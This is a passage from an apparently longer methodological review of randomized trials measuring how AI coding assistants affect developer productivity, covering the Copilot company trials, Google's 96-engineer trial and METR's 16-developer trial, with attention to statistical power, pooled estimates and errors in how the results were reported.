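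## The Accenture and Fortune 100 trials and the pooled 26% estimate

Microsoft's trial alone gives a barely significant estimate. Cui and colleagues combine it with trials of Copilot at Accenture, an IT services company, and at an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer to get the 26% gain they report in their abstract. Neither of these other trials found a significant rise in pull requests. Accenture's trial had few developers. The manufacturer's was the largest of the three, but it compared developers with and without access for only a few weeks.

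### Accenture's trial had good take-up but few pull requests

Accenture ran its trial in Southeast Asian offices from late July to December 2023. It randomized 320 developers individually, assigning 61.3% to the treatment group. Accenture did more than Microsoft to get people to use Copilot. It emailed the treatment group, offered an online training session and asked managers to encourage their teams. Take-up levelled off at just over 60% after a month or two. The control group got access in December but adopted the tool slowly. By April 2024, 69.4% of the treatment group and 24.4% of the control group had used it.

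Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised pull requests at Accenture by 17.94%, with a standard error of 18.72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −19% to 55%, and the minimum detectable effect is 52%. If the true gain was 25%, the trial had about a 27% chance of detecting it.

Low take-up explains less of this imprecision than it did at Microsoft. Over the first 21 weeks, before the control group got access, offering Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 9.41%, with a standard error of 9.65%. Take-up averaged about 50 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, so converting the effect of the offer into the effect of use doubled the standard error, whereas at Microsoft it made the standard error nearly six times as large. But even before this conversion, Accenture's standard error was two and a half times Microsoft's.

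One reason is that the analysis covers only 316 developers, about a fifth as many as at Microsoft. Another is that they completed 0.13 pull requests a week on average, or about one every eight weeks. Cui and colleagues explain that a pull request at Accenture changes a client's live software, so it must pass several stages of review and testing.

At that rate, the control group would complete about 340 pull requests in 21 weeks and the treatment group about 530. Even if every developer were equally productive and pull requests arrived at random, counts this small would give a standard error of about 7% for the effect of offering Copilot. The estimated 18% gain from using Copilot is about one extra pull request per developer per year.

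The Accenture estimate also changed a lot between versions of the study. In slides from October 2024, Cui and colleagues reported a statistically significant gain of 8.69%, with a standard error of 4.37%. The later standard error is more than four times as large and looks more believable, because randomness in the number of pull requests would by itself put the standard error for the effect of use at 10% or more.

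### Why the largest sample gave the least precise estimate

The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its participating developers to use Copilot in September and October 2023, and only the timing of the invitations was random. In the trial's registration, Cui and colleagues describe 432 teams split roughly equally among six weekly waves. Some teams got access about six weeks before others. In this design, called a staggered rollout, teams still waiting for access serve as the control group for teams that already have it.

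The estimated effect of using Copilot is a 54.03% rise in pull requests, with a standard error of 42.63% and a confidence interval from −30% to 138%. The minimum detectable effect is 119%, so the trial could reliably detect an effect only if Copilot more than doubled developers' pull requests. If the true gain was 26%, the trial had about a 9% chance of giving a significant result.

Output at the manufacturer was no noisier than at Microsoft. Developers completed an average of 0.73 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 168% of that average, compared with 173% at Microsoft. The main problem was the short time during which teams could be compared. A staggered rollout provides experimental evidence only while some teams have access and others don't, and a week is most informative when the two groups are equal in size. Only one team in six had access in the first week, and only one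 in six was still waiting in the fifth. If noise was independent from week to week, the whole rollout provided about as much information as an even split lasting four weeks.

Incomplete take-up reduced that information further. Between 30% and 40% of developers at the three companies didn't try Copilot even after they got access, and the manufacturer did nothing to encourage them beyond sending the invitation. Any delay between an invitation and a developer's first use also narrowed the gap in use between early and late teams.

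As a result, Accenture's trial of 316 developers had a standard error less than half that of the manufacturer's trial of 3,030. Per developer, it produced about 50 times as much information about the effect of using Copilot.

The manufacturer could have measured the effect much more precisely with the same people. If half its teams had waited 29 weeks for access, with an average take-up gap of 50 points (as at Accenture) and noise similar to Microsoft's, the standard error would have been about 5% and the minimum detectable effect about 15%. But the companies designed these trials around business needs, and Cui and colleagues report that the manufacturer chose a staggered rollout because managers would postpone access for only a limited time.

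A different analysis might have given a somewhat more precise estimate. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) describes an estimator for rollouts with random timing. It takes the difference in output between groups after one gets access and subtracts a chosen multiple of the difference from before. Random timing makes the earlier difference zero on average, so any multiple gives an unbiased result, and researchers can choose the one that gives the most precise estimate. This can reduce standard errors substantially, but it can't make up for a comparison that ended within weeks.

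### How three estimates become one

Cui and colleagues combine the three estimates in a weighted average, with each trial's weight proportional to one divided by its squared standard error. Of all weighted averages of independent estimates, this one has the smallest standard error:

Pooled estimate = Σ(estimate / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

Pooled SE = 1 / √Σ(1 / SE²)

The published figures reproduce the pooled result exactly:

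| Trial | Developers analysed | Gain in pull requests | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Minimum detectable effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.38% | 12.88% | 2% to 53% | 36% | 63.9% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.94% | 18.72% | −19% to 55% | 52% | 30.3% |
| Fortune 100 company | 3,030 | 54.03% | 42.63% | −30% to 138% | 119% | 5.8% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | 26.08% | 10.30% | 6% to 46% | 29% | 100% |

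The pooled estimate has a P value of about 0.01, which is stronger evidence of a gain than Microsoft's trial gives alone. The size of the gain is still very uncertain. It could plausibly range from 6%, which a manager might barely notice, to 46%, which would be like adding nearly one developer for every two who use the tool. Even together, the three trials had about a 49% chance of detecting a true gain of 20% and about a 16% chance of detecting one of 10%.

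The total of 4,867 developers makes the evidence sound more precise than it is. The manufacturer supplied 62% of them, but its trial has less than 6% of the weight in the pooled estimate. Without that trial, the estimate would be 24.3%, and the standard error would rise only from 10.3% to 10.6%. Without Microsoft's trial, the estimate would be 23.8% with a standard error of 17.1%, and it would not be statistically significant.

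The pooled result also depends on giving more weight to weeks with a larger take-up gap, the method that made Microsoft's estimate significant. Without this weighting, Cui and colleagues get a pooled gain of 18.73%, with a standard error of 15.1% and an interval from −11% to 48%.

Inverse-variance weights are reliable only if the standard errors are. In the October 2024 slides, Cui and colleagues instead took a simple average of the three companies' estimates, which gave a gain of 30.66% with a standard error of 14.42%. Applying inverse-variance weights to the same estimates would have given 11%, because Accenture's standard error was then so small that its trial would have had 91% of the weight. The change in Accenture's standard error therefore affects the pooled figure more than the manufacturer's entire trial does.

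The abstract gives a total of 4,867 developers, 253 fewer than the 5,120 in the study's table of trial designs. Cui and colleagues removed 225 people at Microsoft, mostly because they weren't software developers, and 4 who had left Accenture. They also removed 24 at the manufacturer who had adopted Copilot before their official access date. The version published in *Management Science* has the same total and the same 26.08% estimate.

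The Accenture sample of 320 developers excludes 49 of the original 369 (13%) because they had no recorded output. This exclusion is harmless only if Copilot did not affect whether developers produced anything.

### Whether Copilot's effect differed between companies

The three estimates range from 18% to 54%, but chance could easily explain the spread. The usual test is Cochran's Q, which measures how far each estimate lies from the pooled one in units of its own standard error, then squares and adds these distances:

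Q = Σ((estimate − pooled estimate)² / SE²)

Microsoft contributes 0.01 to Q, Accenture 0.19 and the manufacturer 0.43, for a total of about 0.6. If Copilot's true effect were the same at all three companies, Q would average 2 (its degrees of freedom, the number of trials minus one) and would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time. It would be at least as large as the observed value about 73% of the time.

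However, this test had little chance of finding even a large difference between the companies. If Copilot really raised output by 40% at Microsoft, 20% at the manufacturer and nothing at Accenture, the test would detect a difference only about a third of the time, given these standard errors. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* says that Cochran's Q usually has too little power when trials are few or imprecise. The pooled estimate here combines three trials, while the paper puts the median for medical meta-analyses at 7 to 12, depending on where the meta-analysis was published.

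There are good reasons to expect some difference. Accenture's developers probably work in a wider range of programming languages, including uncommon ones that Copilot may handle less well. Their managers also encouraged them to adopt Copilot, so some may have used it mainly for that reason, while Microsoft's developers were freer to decide based on how useful they expected it to be. The manufacturer's trial took place about a year after Microsoft's began, and Copilot had probably improved by then. Cui and colleagues suggest these explanations but point out that three companies are too few to test them.

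Maier and colleagues found clear differences among the 16 estimates in a larger collection of studies, with a Q of 206 on 15 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would produce. They attribute about 36% of the variation to whether a study took place in a laboratory, a company or an open-source project. Their collection mixes many kinds of study, including some without random assignment, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between companies.

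Whether the effect varies between companies matters to a company that wants to use the 26% estimate as a forecast. The pooled standard error describes uncertainty about Copilot's weighted average effect at these three companies, not at companies in general. A random-effects analysis would allow for differences between companies, but Q is so low that the standard method would estimate no differences and return the same 26%. If true effects varied between companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the estimate for a typical company would be about 27%, with a standard error of about 17%, and would not be statistically significant.

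### The experiment that Accenture abandoned

Accenture had started an earlier Copilot experiment in April 2023, also in Southeast Asia. That month it laid off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants, and abandoned the experiment. The layoffs removed similar shares of both groups, so the remaining 204 developers could still support a fair comparison. The larger problem is that Microsoft stopped recording all Copilot use because it considered the experiment over, so nobody knows how many people in the control group used Copilot before October 2023.

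Cui and colleagues assumed that none of them did and estimated that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39.18%, with a standard error of 36.78%. The interval runs from −111% to 33%. It can include an impossible fall of more than 100% because the analysis divides the estimated change in weekly pull requests by a very low average, 0.08. The minimum detectable effect is 103%, so the negative estimate is weak evidence that Copilot did harm.

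If some control developers were using Copilot, the assumption overstates the take-up gap. Correcting the gap would move the estimate further below zero but would also increase its standard error.

Including the abandoned experiment lowers the pooled gain from 26.08% to 21.34% and the standard error from 10.3% to 9.92%. The interval becomes 2% to 41%, and the P value rises from about 0.01 to 0.03. The experiment has 7% of the weight but moves the estimate by nearly 5 percentage points because its result is so far from the others.

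Missing data is a sound reason to leave the experiment out of the main analysis. Still, it was the only one with a negative estimate for pull requests, and leaving it out made the main estimate larger. Cui and colleagues report the estimate with and without it, and the two differ by less than half a standard error.

### A tighter estimate that relies on a stronger assumption

Cui and colleagues also report a much more precise estimate, a pooled gain of 6.24% with a standard error of 1.72%. Its confidence interval runs from 3% to 10%, and its minimum detectable effect is about 5%. The experimental analysis would need about 36 times as much data to match that precision.

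The smaller figure comes from difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a developer's output after starting to use Copilot and subtracts the change over the same period among developers who weren't using it. Unlike the experimental analysis, which uses only the differences in Copilot use that the lottery created, this method uses everyone who adopted the tool, whenever and for whatever reason, including people in the control group who signed up later. That provides much more data, but the comparison is no longer random.

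The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as everyone else's if they hadn't adopted Copilot. If developers sign up when they start coding-heavy projects, their output would have risen anyway, and the estimate would be too high. If they tend to try new tools during quiet periods, the estimate could be too low. The standard error of 1.72% covers only chance variation and doesn't account for either bias.

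| Trial | Experimental estimate (standard error) | Difference-in-differences estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38% (12.88%) | 7.63% (2.49%) |
| Accenture | 17.94% (18.72%) | 52.65% (9.46%) |
| Fortune 100 company | 54.03% (42.63%) | 1.70% (2.47%) |
| Pooled | 26.08% (10.30%) | 6.24% (1.72%) |

The results for individual companies are a reason for caution. Accenture's estimate of 52.65% is far above the other two, and the Q statistic for the difference-in-differences column is about 28, which would almost never happen by chance. But when Cui and colleagues used a Poisson model, which is designed for counts and estimates percentage changes directly, Accenture's figure fell to 22.54%. The pooled figure barely changed, at 5.23%, because Accenture has only about 3% of the weight in this analysis.

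The pooled difference-in-differences estimate of 6.24% falls just inside the experimental interval, which starts at 5.9%. The two pooled estimates are about 1.9 experimental standard errors apart, so the gap is hard to explain by chance alone, but they don't clearly contradict each other. They also apply to different groups, the experimental estimate to developers who adopted Copilot because of the offer and the other to everyone who adopted it.

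If the true gain was close to 6%, the experiments would have had only about a 9% chance of detecting it, and any significant positive estimate would have been at least three times too large. The experimental estimate is less prone to bias than the smaller one, but it is stronger evidence that there is a gain than of how large the gain is. The smaller estimate suggests that the true gain could be near the bottom of the experimental interval, though it can't establish that by itself.

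Using difference-in-differences, Cui and colleagues find a gain of about 2% in a developer's first three months with Copilot and about 11% after that, which would be consistent with developers learning to use the tool better. The experimental estimates for the same periods are both 32%, with standard errors of 18% and 22%, so they are too imprecise to reliably detect an improvement of that size.

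### Commits and builds tell a less consistent story

The study also measured commits and builds at Microsoft and Accenture, but had no such data from the manufacturer. Pooled across the two companies, commits rose by 13.55% (standard error 10.0%), which is not statistically significant, and builds rose by a significant 38.38% (standard error 12.55%). The commit estimate alone would be inconclusive, while the build estimate alone would make the effect look larger and better established than the pull request estimate does.

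The rise in builds came largely from Accenture, where they increased by 92.40% (standard error 26.78%). Commits there fell by 4.48% (standard error 21.88%), and the build success rate fell by 17.40% (standard error 7.12%). Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and compiled the code to see whether it worked. If so, some of the extra builds were failed attempts rather than extra output.

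If Copilot had no effect and the study's four outcomes were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. The rise in Accenture's builds has a P value of about 0.0006, which is too small to be explained by testing four outcomes. The fall in its build success rate is less certain, because its P value rises from about 0.015 to about 0.06 after a standard correction for four tests.

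## Google's internal trial with 96 engineers

The trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer counted pull requests over weeks or months of ordinary work. Google instead timed a single task, as in the Copilot laboratory experiment, but with its own engineers and a task closer to their jobs. Elise Paradis and her colleagues at Google ran the trial in June and July 2024 and report it in *How much does AI impact development speed?*. Their preferred estimate is that AI features cut the time on the task by 21%. This estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level, though other papers often repeat it as an established result.

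### A task designed to resemble work at Google

A team independent of the researchers recruited full-time engineers by email. Participants had to have worked at Google for at least a year, be proficient in C++ and have some experience with the kind of system the task involved. After all 96 had filled in a questionnaire and received training on the AI features, the researchers randomly assigned 48 to work with the features on and 48 with them off.

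The trial tested three AI features: one suggests code as the developer types, one adjusts pasted code to fit its surroundings, and one turns a written request into a suggested edit. Engineers across Google could already use all three. Everyone in the AI group had training and instructions to use the features, so low take-up was probably not the problem it had been at Microsoft. But some engineers in the control group had to give up tools they were used to, which may have slowed them down.

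The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that logs messages from a made-up product to Google's internal storage. This meant writing new code and editing build, data structure and test files. The task was complete when all tests passed. Eight engineers tried it beforehand, and the researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

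Google measured task times from activity logs, which covered the code editor and related tools such as code search. The clock started when an engineer created a workspace for the task and stopped at the last recorded interaction with the editor. All but three of the 96 engineers finished, so dropouts matter much less than in the Copilot experiment, where 25 of 95 didn't finish.

### Three estimates from the same trial

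Paradis and colleagues report enough to calculate the effect in three ways:

| Analysis | Time reduction | Speed multiple | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | 16% | 1.19 | 5% more time to 37% less | 0.14 |
| Log time, unadjusted | 26% | 1.35 | 2% to 44% less time | 0.038 |
| Log time, adjusted | 21% | 1.27 | 3% more time to 40% less | 0.086 |

The engineers who finished took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without it, a difference of 18 minutes. The published standard errors for the two averages are 9.3 and 8.1 minutes, so the standard error of the difference is √(9.3² + 8.1²), or about 12 minutes. The interval and P value in the first row are calculated from this difference and its standard error.

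The researchers tested the logarithm of time instead, which gives an unadjusted difference of about 0.30, or 26% less time. This is larger than the 16% difference in average minutes because an average in minutes gives more weight to the slowest people, and times were more spread out in the AI group, with a standard deviation of about 64 minutes compared with 55 in the control group. The 16% is the relevant figure for a company estimating the total hours it would save.

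The log scale also gives more weight to very short times. Removing the shortest recorded time, 4.4 minutes, would shrink the 0.30 difference by about 0.06 if it came from the AI group, or increase it by about 0.06 if it came from the control group. The adjusted analyses cover all 96 engineers, including the three who didn't finish, so an engineer who gave up early would count as fast.

### Why the adjusted result is not significant

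The 21% comes from a model that adjusts for how senior each engineer was, how many hours a day they coded and how often they already used AI tools. Its estimate is −0.24 on the log scale, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.03. That converts to 21% less time, with a range from 40% less to 3% more.

A difference in daily coding time explains most of the change from 26% to 21%. By chance, 44% of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. In the adjusted model, engineers who coded that much were 0.38 faster on the log scale, whether or not they had AI. The 16-percentage-point gap would therefore make the AI group look about 0.06 faster (0.16 × 0.38) even if the AI features did nothing. Subtracting that from 0.30 leaves 0.24.

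This is a good reason to prefer the adjusted estimate. The engineers reported their coding hours before the random assignment, so the AI features can't have affected their answers. But the adjustment improved precision only a little, because the model explains only about 10% of the variation in log time.

The researchers fitted three adjusted models and preferred the one with the best statistical fit. Adding familiarity with C++ and with the type of task to that model gave an estimated 22% reduction in time, which was also not significant. A model with only those two factors gave a 26% reduction, which was significant. The choice of model therefore determines whether the result is significant at the 5% level, although the estimates differ by less than half a standard error. A P value of 0.086 is only slightly weaker evidence than one of 0.038, and neither is conclusive.

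In their abstract, Paradis and colleagues write that AI "significantly shortened" the time and give 21% as their best estimate of the effect. The significance comes from the unadjusted analysis and the 21% from the adjusted one, but readers can easily take them for a single result. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) gives the reduction of about 21% without an interval or a P value. A table of earlier studies in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and Rush, 2025), the paper on METR's first trial, lists the result as "21% faster". *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) and *Echoes of AI* both mention that the result lost significance after adjustment, but they give the estimate before adjustment as 21% when it was 26%.

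The "21% faster" figure is also a time reduction mislabelled as a speed increase. Taking 21% less time means working 27% faster. The interval for speed runs from 3% slower to 67% faster.

The adjusted interval excludes a reduction of more than 40% and a slowdown of more than 3%. Paradis and colleagues call their estimate "significantly smaller" than the Copilot experiment's 56%, and they think the main reason is that freelancers vary more in experience than Google engineers do. But the 56% is very uncertain. With the rough log-scale interval calculated earlier for that experiment, the difference between the two estimates has a P value of about 0.08, so it could be partly or wholly chance.

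### Errors in the published figures

Several apparent slips make the paper harder to check. Paradis and colleagues give the overall average as 104.4 minutes with a "standard error" of 60.3, which must be the standard deviation. With 96 people, a standard error of 60 minutes would imply a standard deviation of nearly 600 minutes, but the longest recorded time was 271 minutes. The real standard error is about 6 minutes.

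They also give the average log time as 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the control group, which would mean the engineers with AI were slower. Every other figure, including the averages in minutes and all the adjusted estimates, shows they were faster, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped. Both slips remain in the latest version of the preprint, from November 2024.

The researchers' description of their results has two smaller problems. They say they used Student's t-test, but the 83.6 degrees of freedom they report belong to Welch's version, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. A footnote also gives the 21% alongside an interval of −0.51 to 0.03 that is still in log units. Anyone who read those numbers as percentages would think the interval extended to a 51% reduction, when it extends only to 40%.

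None of this changes the estimates, which can be checked against each other.

### Whether the trial was adequately powered

The standard deviation of log time was 0.69. That happens to be the logarithm of 2, so an engineer one standard deviation slower than the typical one took twice as long. With 48 people in each group, the formula for the standard error gives:

SE = 0.69 × √(1/48 + 1/48) = 0.14

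This matches the standard errors that Paradis and colleagues report for their adjusted models. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.39 on the log scale, which is about 33% less time or a speed multiple of about 1.5. The trial could reliably detect a slowdown only if the task took at least about 48% longer.

The researchers state that the study was "adequately powered to test our main effect" but don't say for what effect size. They hypothesized that AI would save time in line with two published results, the 56% reduction in the Copilot experiment and the 26% rise in pull requests found by Cui and colleagues. The trial would almost certainly have detected a true reduction of 56%. But a 26% rise in throughput corresponds to only 21% less time, and the trial had about a 40% chance of detecting a true reduction of that size.

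That comparison is a little unfair to the trial, because developers don't spend all their time coding. If coding takes half their time and AI speeds up only that half, a 26% rise in throughput requires a 41% cut in coding time. The trial had about a 97% chance of detecting a cut that large.

In the meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, AI raised programming productivity by an average of 0.33 standard deviations across all 16 estimates, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The Google trial had about 37% power to detect an effect of that size. It had 95% power to detect the meta-analysis's average for laboratory experiments (0.73) and 15% power to detect its average for studies in companies (0.19). Google's trial gave company engineers a laboratory task, so it isn't obvious which average applies. The trial had adequate power to detect an effect as large as those in earlier laboratory studies,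 but not one as small as its own best estimate.

### How far a significant estimate would exaggerate

With a standard error of 0.14, an estimate must reach about 0.28 on the log scale, a 24% reduction in time, to be significant. If AI really saved 21%, the trial could give a significant result only by overestimating the effect.

Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019) work through almost the same case in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*. They assume two groups of 48 and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which they consider a reasonable average for psychology. They find that such a study has 40% power and that its significant estimates exaggerate the effect by a factor of 1.58 on average. Google's adjusted estimate is also 0.35 standard deviations (0.24/0.69). If the true reduction in the Google trial were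 21%, significant estimates would average about 32%.

Researchers often call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Altoè and colleagues warn against assuming that an effect must be especially strong because it shows up even in a small, noisy study. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) puts the average exaggeration at up to 1.4 times even at 50% power, though significant estimates with the wrong sign become very rare once power exceeds about 30%.

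The same calculation for other true effects gives:

| True time reduction | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 31% |
| 30% | 72% | 35% |
| 40% | 95% | 41% |

True reductions of 10% and 20% would produce nearly the same significant estimates, so a significant result from this trial would do little to distinguish between them. Power as low as 12% is not unusual. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the median randomized trial had an estimated power of 13%, at which significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

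The warning applies most directly to the unadjusted 26%, which was barely significant, and less to the 21%, because Paradis and colleagues chose that estimate even though it wasn't significant. If they had picked the analysis with the lowest P value, their headline figure would have been larger and probably further from the truth.

### Why the evidence on who benefits is weaker still

Paradis and colleagues also tested whether AI helped more if engineers coded for longer each day, were more senior or already used AI tools often. None of these three interaction effects was statistically significant.

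Interactions are harder to measure than main effects because they compare two differences, each from a smaller group. Only about 21 people in the AI group and 13 in the control group coded for at least five hours a day, so the estimated effect of AI on heavy coders is based on those 34 people. When two subgroups are equal in size, the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Raising it to the same ratio takes 4², or 16, times the sample, as the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains.

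In Google's trial, the interaction between AI and daily coding hours has a standard error of 0.29, about twice the 0.14 for the main effect. The estimate is −0.29, one standard error from zero, which gives a P value of about 0.32. Taken literally, this means that AI cut the time by 13% for engineers who coded less and 35% for those who coded more. But the confidence interval also includes the possibility that AI helped the heavy coders considerably less than the others. If the true interaction was half the size of the 0.24 main effect, the trial had about a 7% chance of detecting it, and an estimate in the right direction would have had to be nearly five times the true size to be significant.

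Paradis and colleagues nevertheless call this hypothesis "partially supported" and mention the effect in their abstract. One reason they give is that the model containing the interaction was significant as a whole (P = 0.018). That P value tests whether AI use, coding hours and their interaction together predict task time. Engineers who code more were faster anyway, so the model could be significant without any interaction.

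The evidence on seniority is even weaker. The interaction between seniority and AI has a P value of 0.706, so the pattern could easily be chance. The researchers reject the hypothesis in their results, but in the discussion they say their data suggest senior developers may gain more from AI, and they propose that AI can't yet close a skill gap on complex tasks. *Echoes of AI* then repeats the pattern as a finding that senior participants were faster with AI than juniors. Senior engineers were faster, by about 15% for each job level, but that estimate covers engineers both with and without AI, so it doesn't show that AI helped senior engineers more.

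Wittig (2026) found a similar problem across the field in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants. Reported benefits were more consistent in studies of perceptions and in results described as tendencies than in objective measurements or statistically tested results.

The interaction with engineers' earlier use of AI tools had a P value of 0.235. Paradis and colleagues suggest several reasons besides low power why experience might not have helped, such as the features being easy for newcomers to learn quickly. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations or show that experience made no difference.

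## METR's early-2025 trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers complete 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Google's trial, by contrast, gave one task to each of 96 engineers. Becker and Rush report that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers had expected to save time. The standard error is slightly more than half that of Google's trial, but the slowdown is barely statistically significant.

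### Assigning tasks instead of developers

METR sought developers who regularly worked on large, established open-source projects. It received 51 responses to an interest survey, narrowed them to about 20 developers with enough experience with their projects, and ended up with 16. It stopped collecting work from three people, two because their projects had paused development and one because of widespread cheating. On average, the 16 had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

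Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they already wanted to do, split if possible into tasks of two hours or less. One task was to fix a tool that splits text into sentences, because it counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developers forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. AI was allowed on 136 of the completed tasks and not allowed on 110. The uneven split raises the standard error by less than 1%.

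On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent revising code after another developer had reviewed it.

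Fixing the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of the company trials, where developers with AI could have completed more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones. But developers could still vary how much work they put into each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean they did more than they otherwise would have, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.16).

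### From log times to 19% more time

Becker and Rush estimated the effect with a regression on the log scale:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on that task and 0 if not. The forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI, even for tasks where AI was allowed, because it measures the task's size. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the assignment can't have influenced them.

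The estimate of β is about 0.174, which converts to 19% more time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more (METR, 2026). As a speed multiple, the measure used for the other trials, this is 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98, so developers worked 16% more slowly. Becker and Rush acknowledge that calling the change in time a "slowdown" is a mild abuse of language.

On the log scale, the interval runs from 0.020 to 0.329, which implies a standard error of 0.079. The estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, for a P value of about 0.03.

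The estimated 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, but low take-up was a much smaller problem than at Microsoft. METR staff labelled developers' activity in a sample of the screen recordings. Developers prompted no AI model in 16% of the recordings where AI was allowed, and used AI in 3 of the 54 where it wasn't. The gap in use was therefore about 78 percentage points, compared with 18 at Microsoft. Dividing β by this gap would raise the estimated slowdown to about 25% and leave the P value unchanged. That correction is probably too large, because the 16% figure doesn't count autocomplete as AI use, and developers used autocomplete on most tasks where it was allowed.

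### Which effects the trial could detect

A standard error of 0.079 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.22 on the log scale, which is 20% less time or 25% more. The trial's power against a range of true effects was:

| True effect of AI on time | Speed multiple | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less | 1.43 | 99% |
| 20% less | 1.25 | 81% |
| 10% less | 1.11 | 27% |
| 10% more | 0.91 | 23% |
| 19% more | 0.84 | 60% |
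| 30% more | 0.77 | 91% |

If AI really made these developers take 19% longer, a repeat of the trial would have about a 60% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

An estimate had to reach 17% more time (or 14% less) to be significant, so the published 19% slowdown is only just significant. As with the other trials, a significant estimate is likely to be somewhat too large. Significant estimates of a slowdown would average 25% if the true slowdown was 19%, and 22% if it was 10%. The published estimate is lower than both averages, but we can't tell from it whether the true slowdown was 10% or 30%, since the interval includes both.

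### How 16 developers gave a tighter estimate than 96

Google's standard error was 0.14. METR's trial therefore contains about three times as much information about the effect of AI, from a sixth as many people. METR's standard error breaks down like this:

SE = 0.62 × √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.079

The 0.62 is the standard deviation of log time after adjusting for the forecasts, calculated from the published interval. It is slightly smaller than Google's 0.69, even though Google's engineers all did the same task and METR's developers did everything from quick fixes to work lasting several hours. Most of the gain in precision comes from the number of tasks. With Google's 0.69, METR's 246 tasks would still have given a standard error of 0.088.

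METR's trial needed fewer developers than Google's, but it produced about the same amount of information per hour of work. METR's developers spent about 490 hours on their tasks, while Google's engineers spent about 170, and METR's trial produced about three times as much information.

Sixteen people could supply that much information only because each of them worked both with and without AI. A slow developer was slow in both conditions, so general speed cancelled out of the comparison. In Google's trial, each engineer worked in only one condition, so a slow engineer made that group look slower. METR notes that its trial would have had lower power if each developer had been assigned to use AI for all tasks or for none. If just 10% of the leftover variation came from differences between developers, assigning 8 to each group would have raised the standard error by more than half.

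The forecasts did the rest. In minutes, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. A correlation of 0.6 means that the forecasts explain 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in times, and the number of tasks needed for a given precision falls in proportion:

Tasks needed without forecasts = 246 / (1 − 0.6²) = 384

Asking developers to forecast how long each task would take therefore improved precision about as much as adding 140 tasks, which would have cost METR about $40,000 at two hours per task and $150 an hour. The two reported correlations give a range of 130 to 170 extra tasks. These estimates are approximate because the regression uses logarithms and because, for tasks with AI, the reported correlation is with the forecast that assumed AI.

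Without the forecasts, the standard error would have been about 0.099 instead of 0.079, and the minimum detectable effect would have been 24% less time or 32% more. An estimate of 19% more time would then have had a P value of about 0.08. Forecasts also capture much of the difference between developers, since people who work slowly or pick large tasks tend to forecast longer times. Becker and Rush found that, given the forecasts, knowing which developer did a task explained very little more.

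### Whether 246 tasks are 246 independent observations

The trial's precision comes from the number of tasks, and the main objection to it is that the tasks came from only 16 developers. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a statistics exercise based on METR's public data, Reinhart (2025) describes the tasks as repeated observations of each developer and suggests a random-effects model. Such a model treats the developers as a sample from a larger population and can let AI's effect vary among them.

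How much this matters depends on whom the estimate is meant to describe. If it describes only these 16 developers, chance enters mainly through random assignment, which METR did separately for each task. A developer's tasks may well resemble each other, but randomization spread them across both conditions, whereas Microsoft often assigned a whole team to one condition. Similarity between one developer's tasks therefore doesn't necessarily raise the standard error the way team assignment did at Microsoft.

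The standard errors behind the published interval allow some tasks to be less predictable than others but treat the tasks as independent. Becker and Rush defend this by arguing that they assigned tasks individually and didn't choose the developers at random. They accept that clustering the standard errors by developer, which allows for similarity between one person's tasks, would be appropriate if one treats the 16 developers as a random sample.

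For developers in general, the objection has more force. A different 16 people might have gained or lost more from AI, and giving the same 16 more tasks would do nothing to reduce that uncertainty. If τ is the standard deviation of AI's true effect across developers, on the log scale, the standard error becomes roughly:

SE for developers in general = √(0.079² + τ²/13.6)

The divisor is 13.6, not 16, because the developers completed between 2 and 28 tasks each, and those with more tasks count for more. The interval then depends on how much the effect varies:

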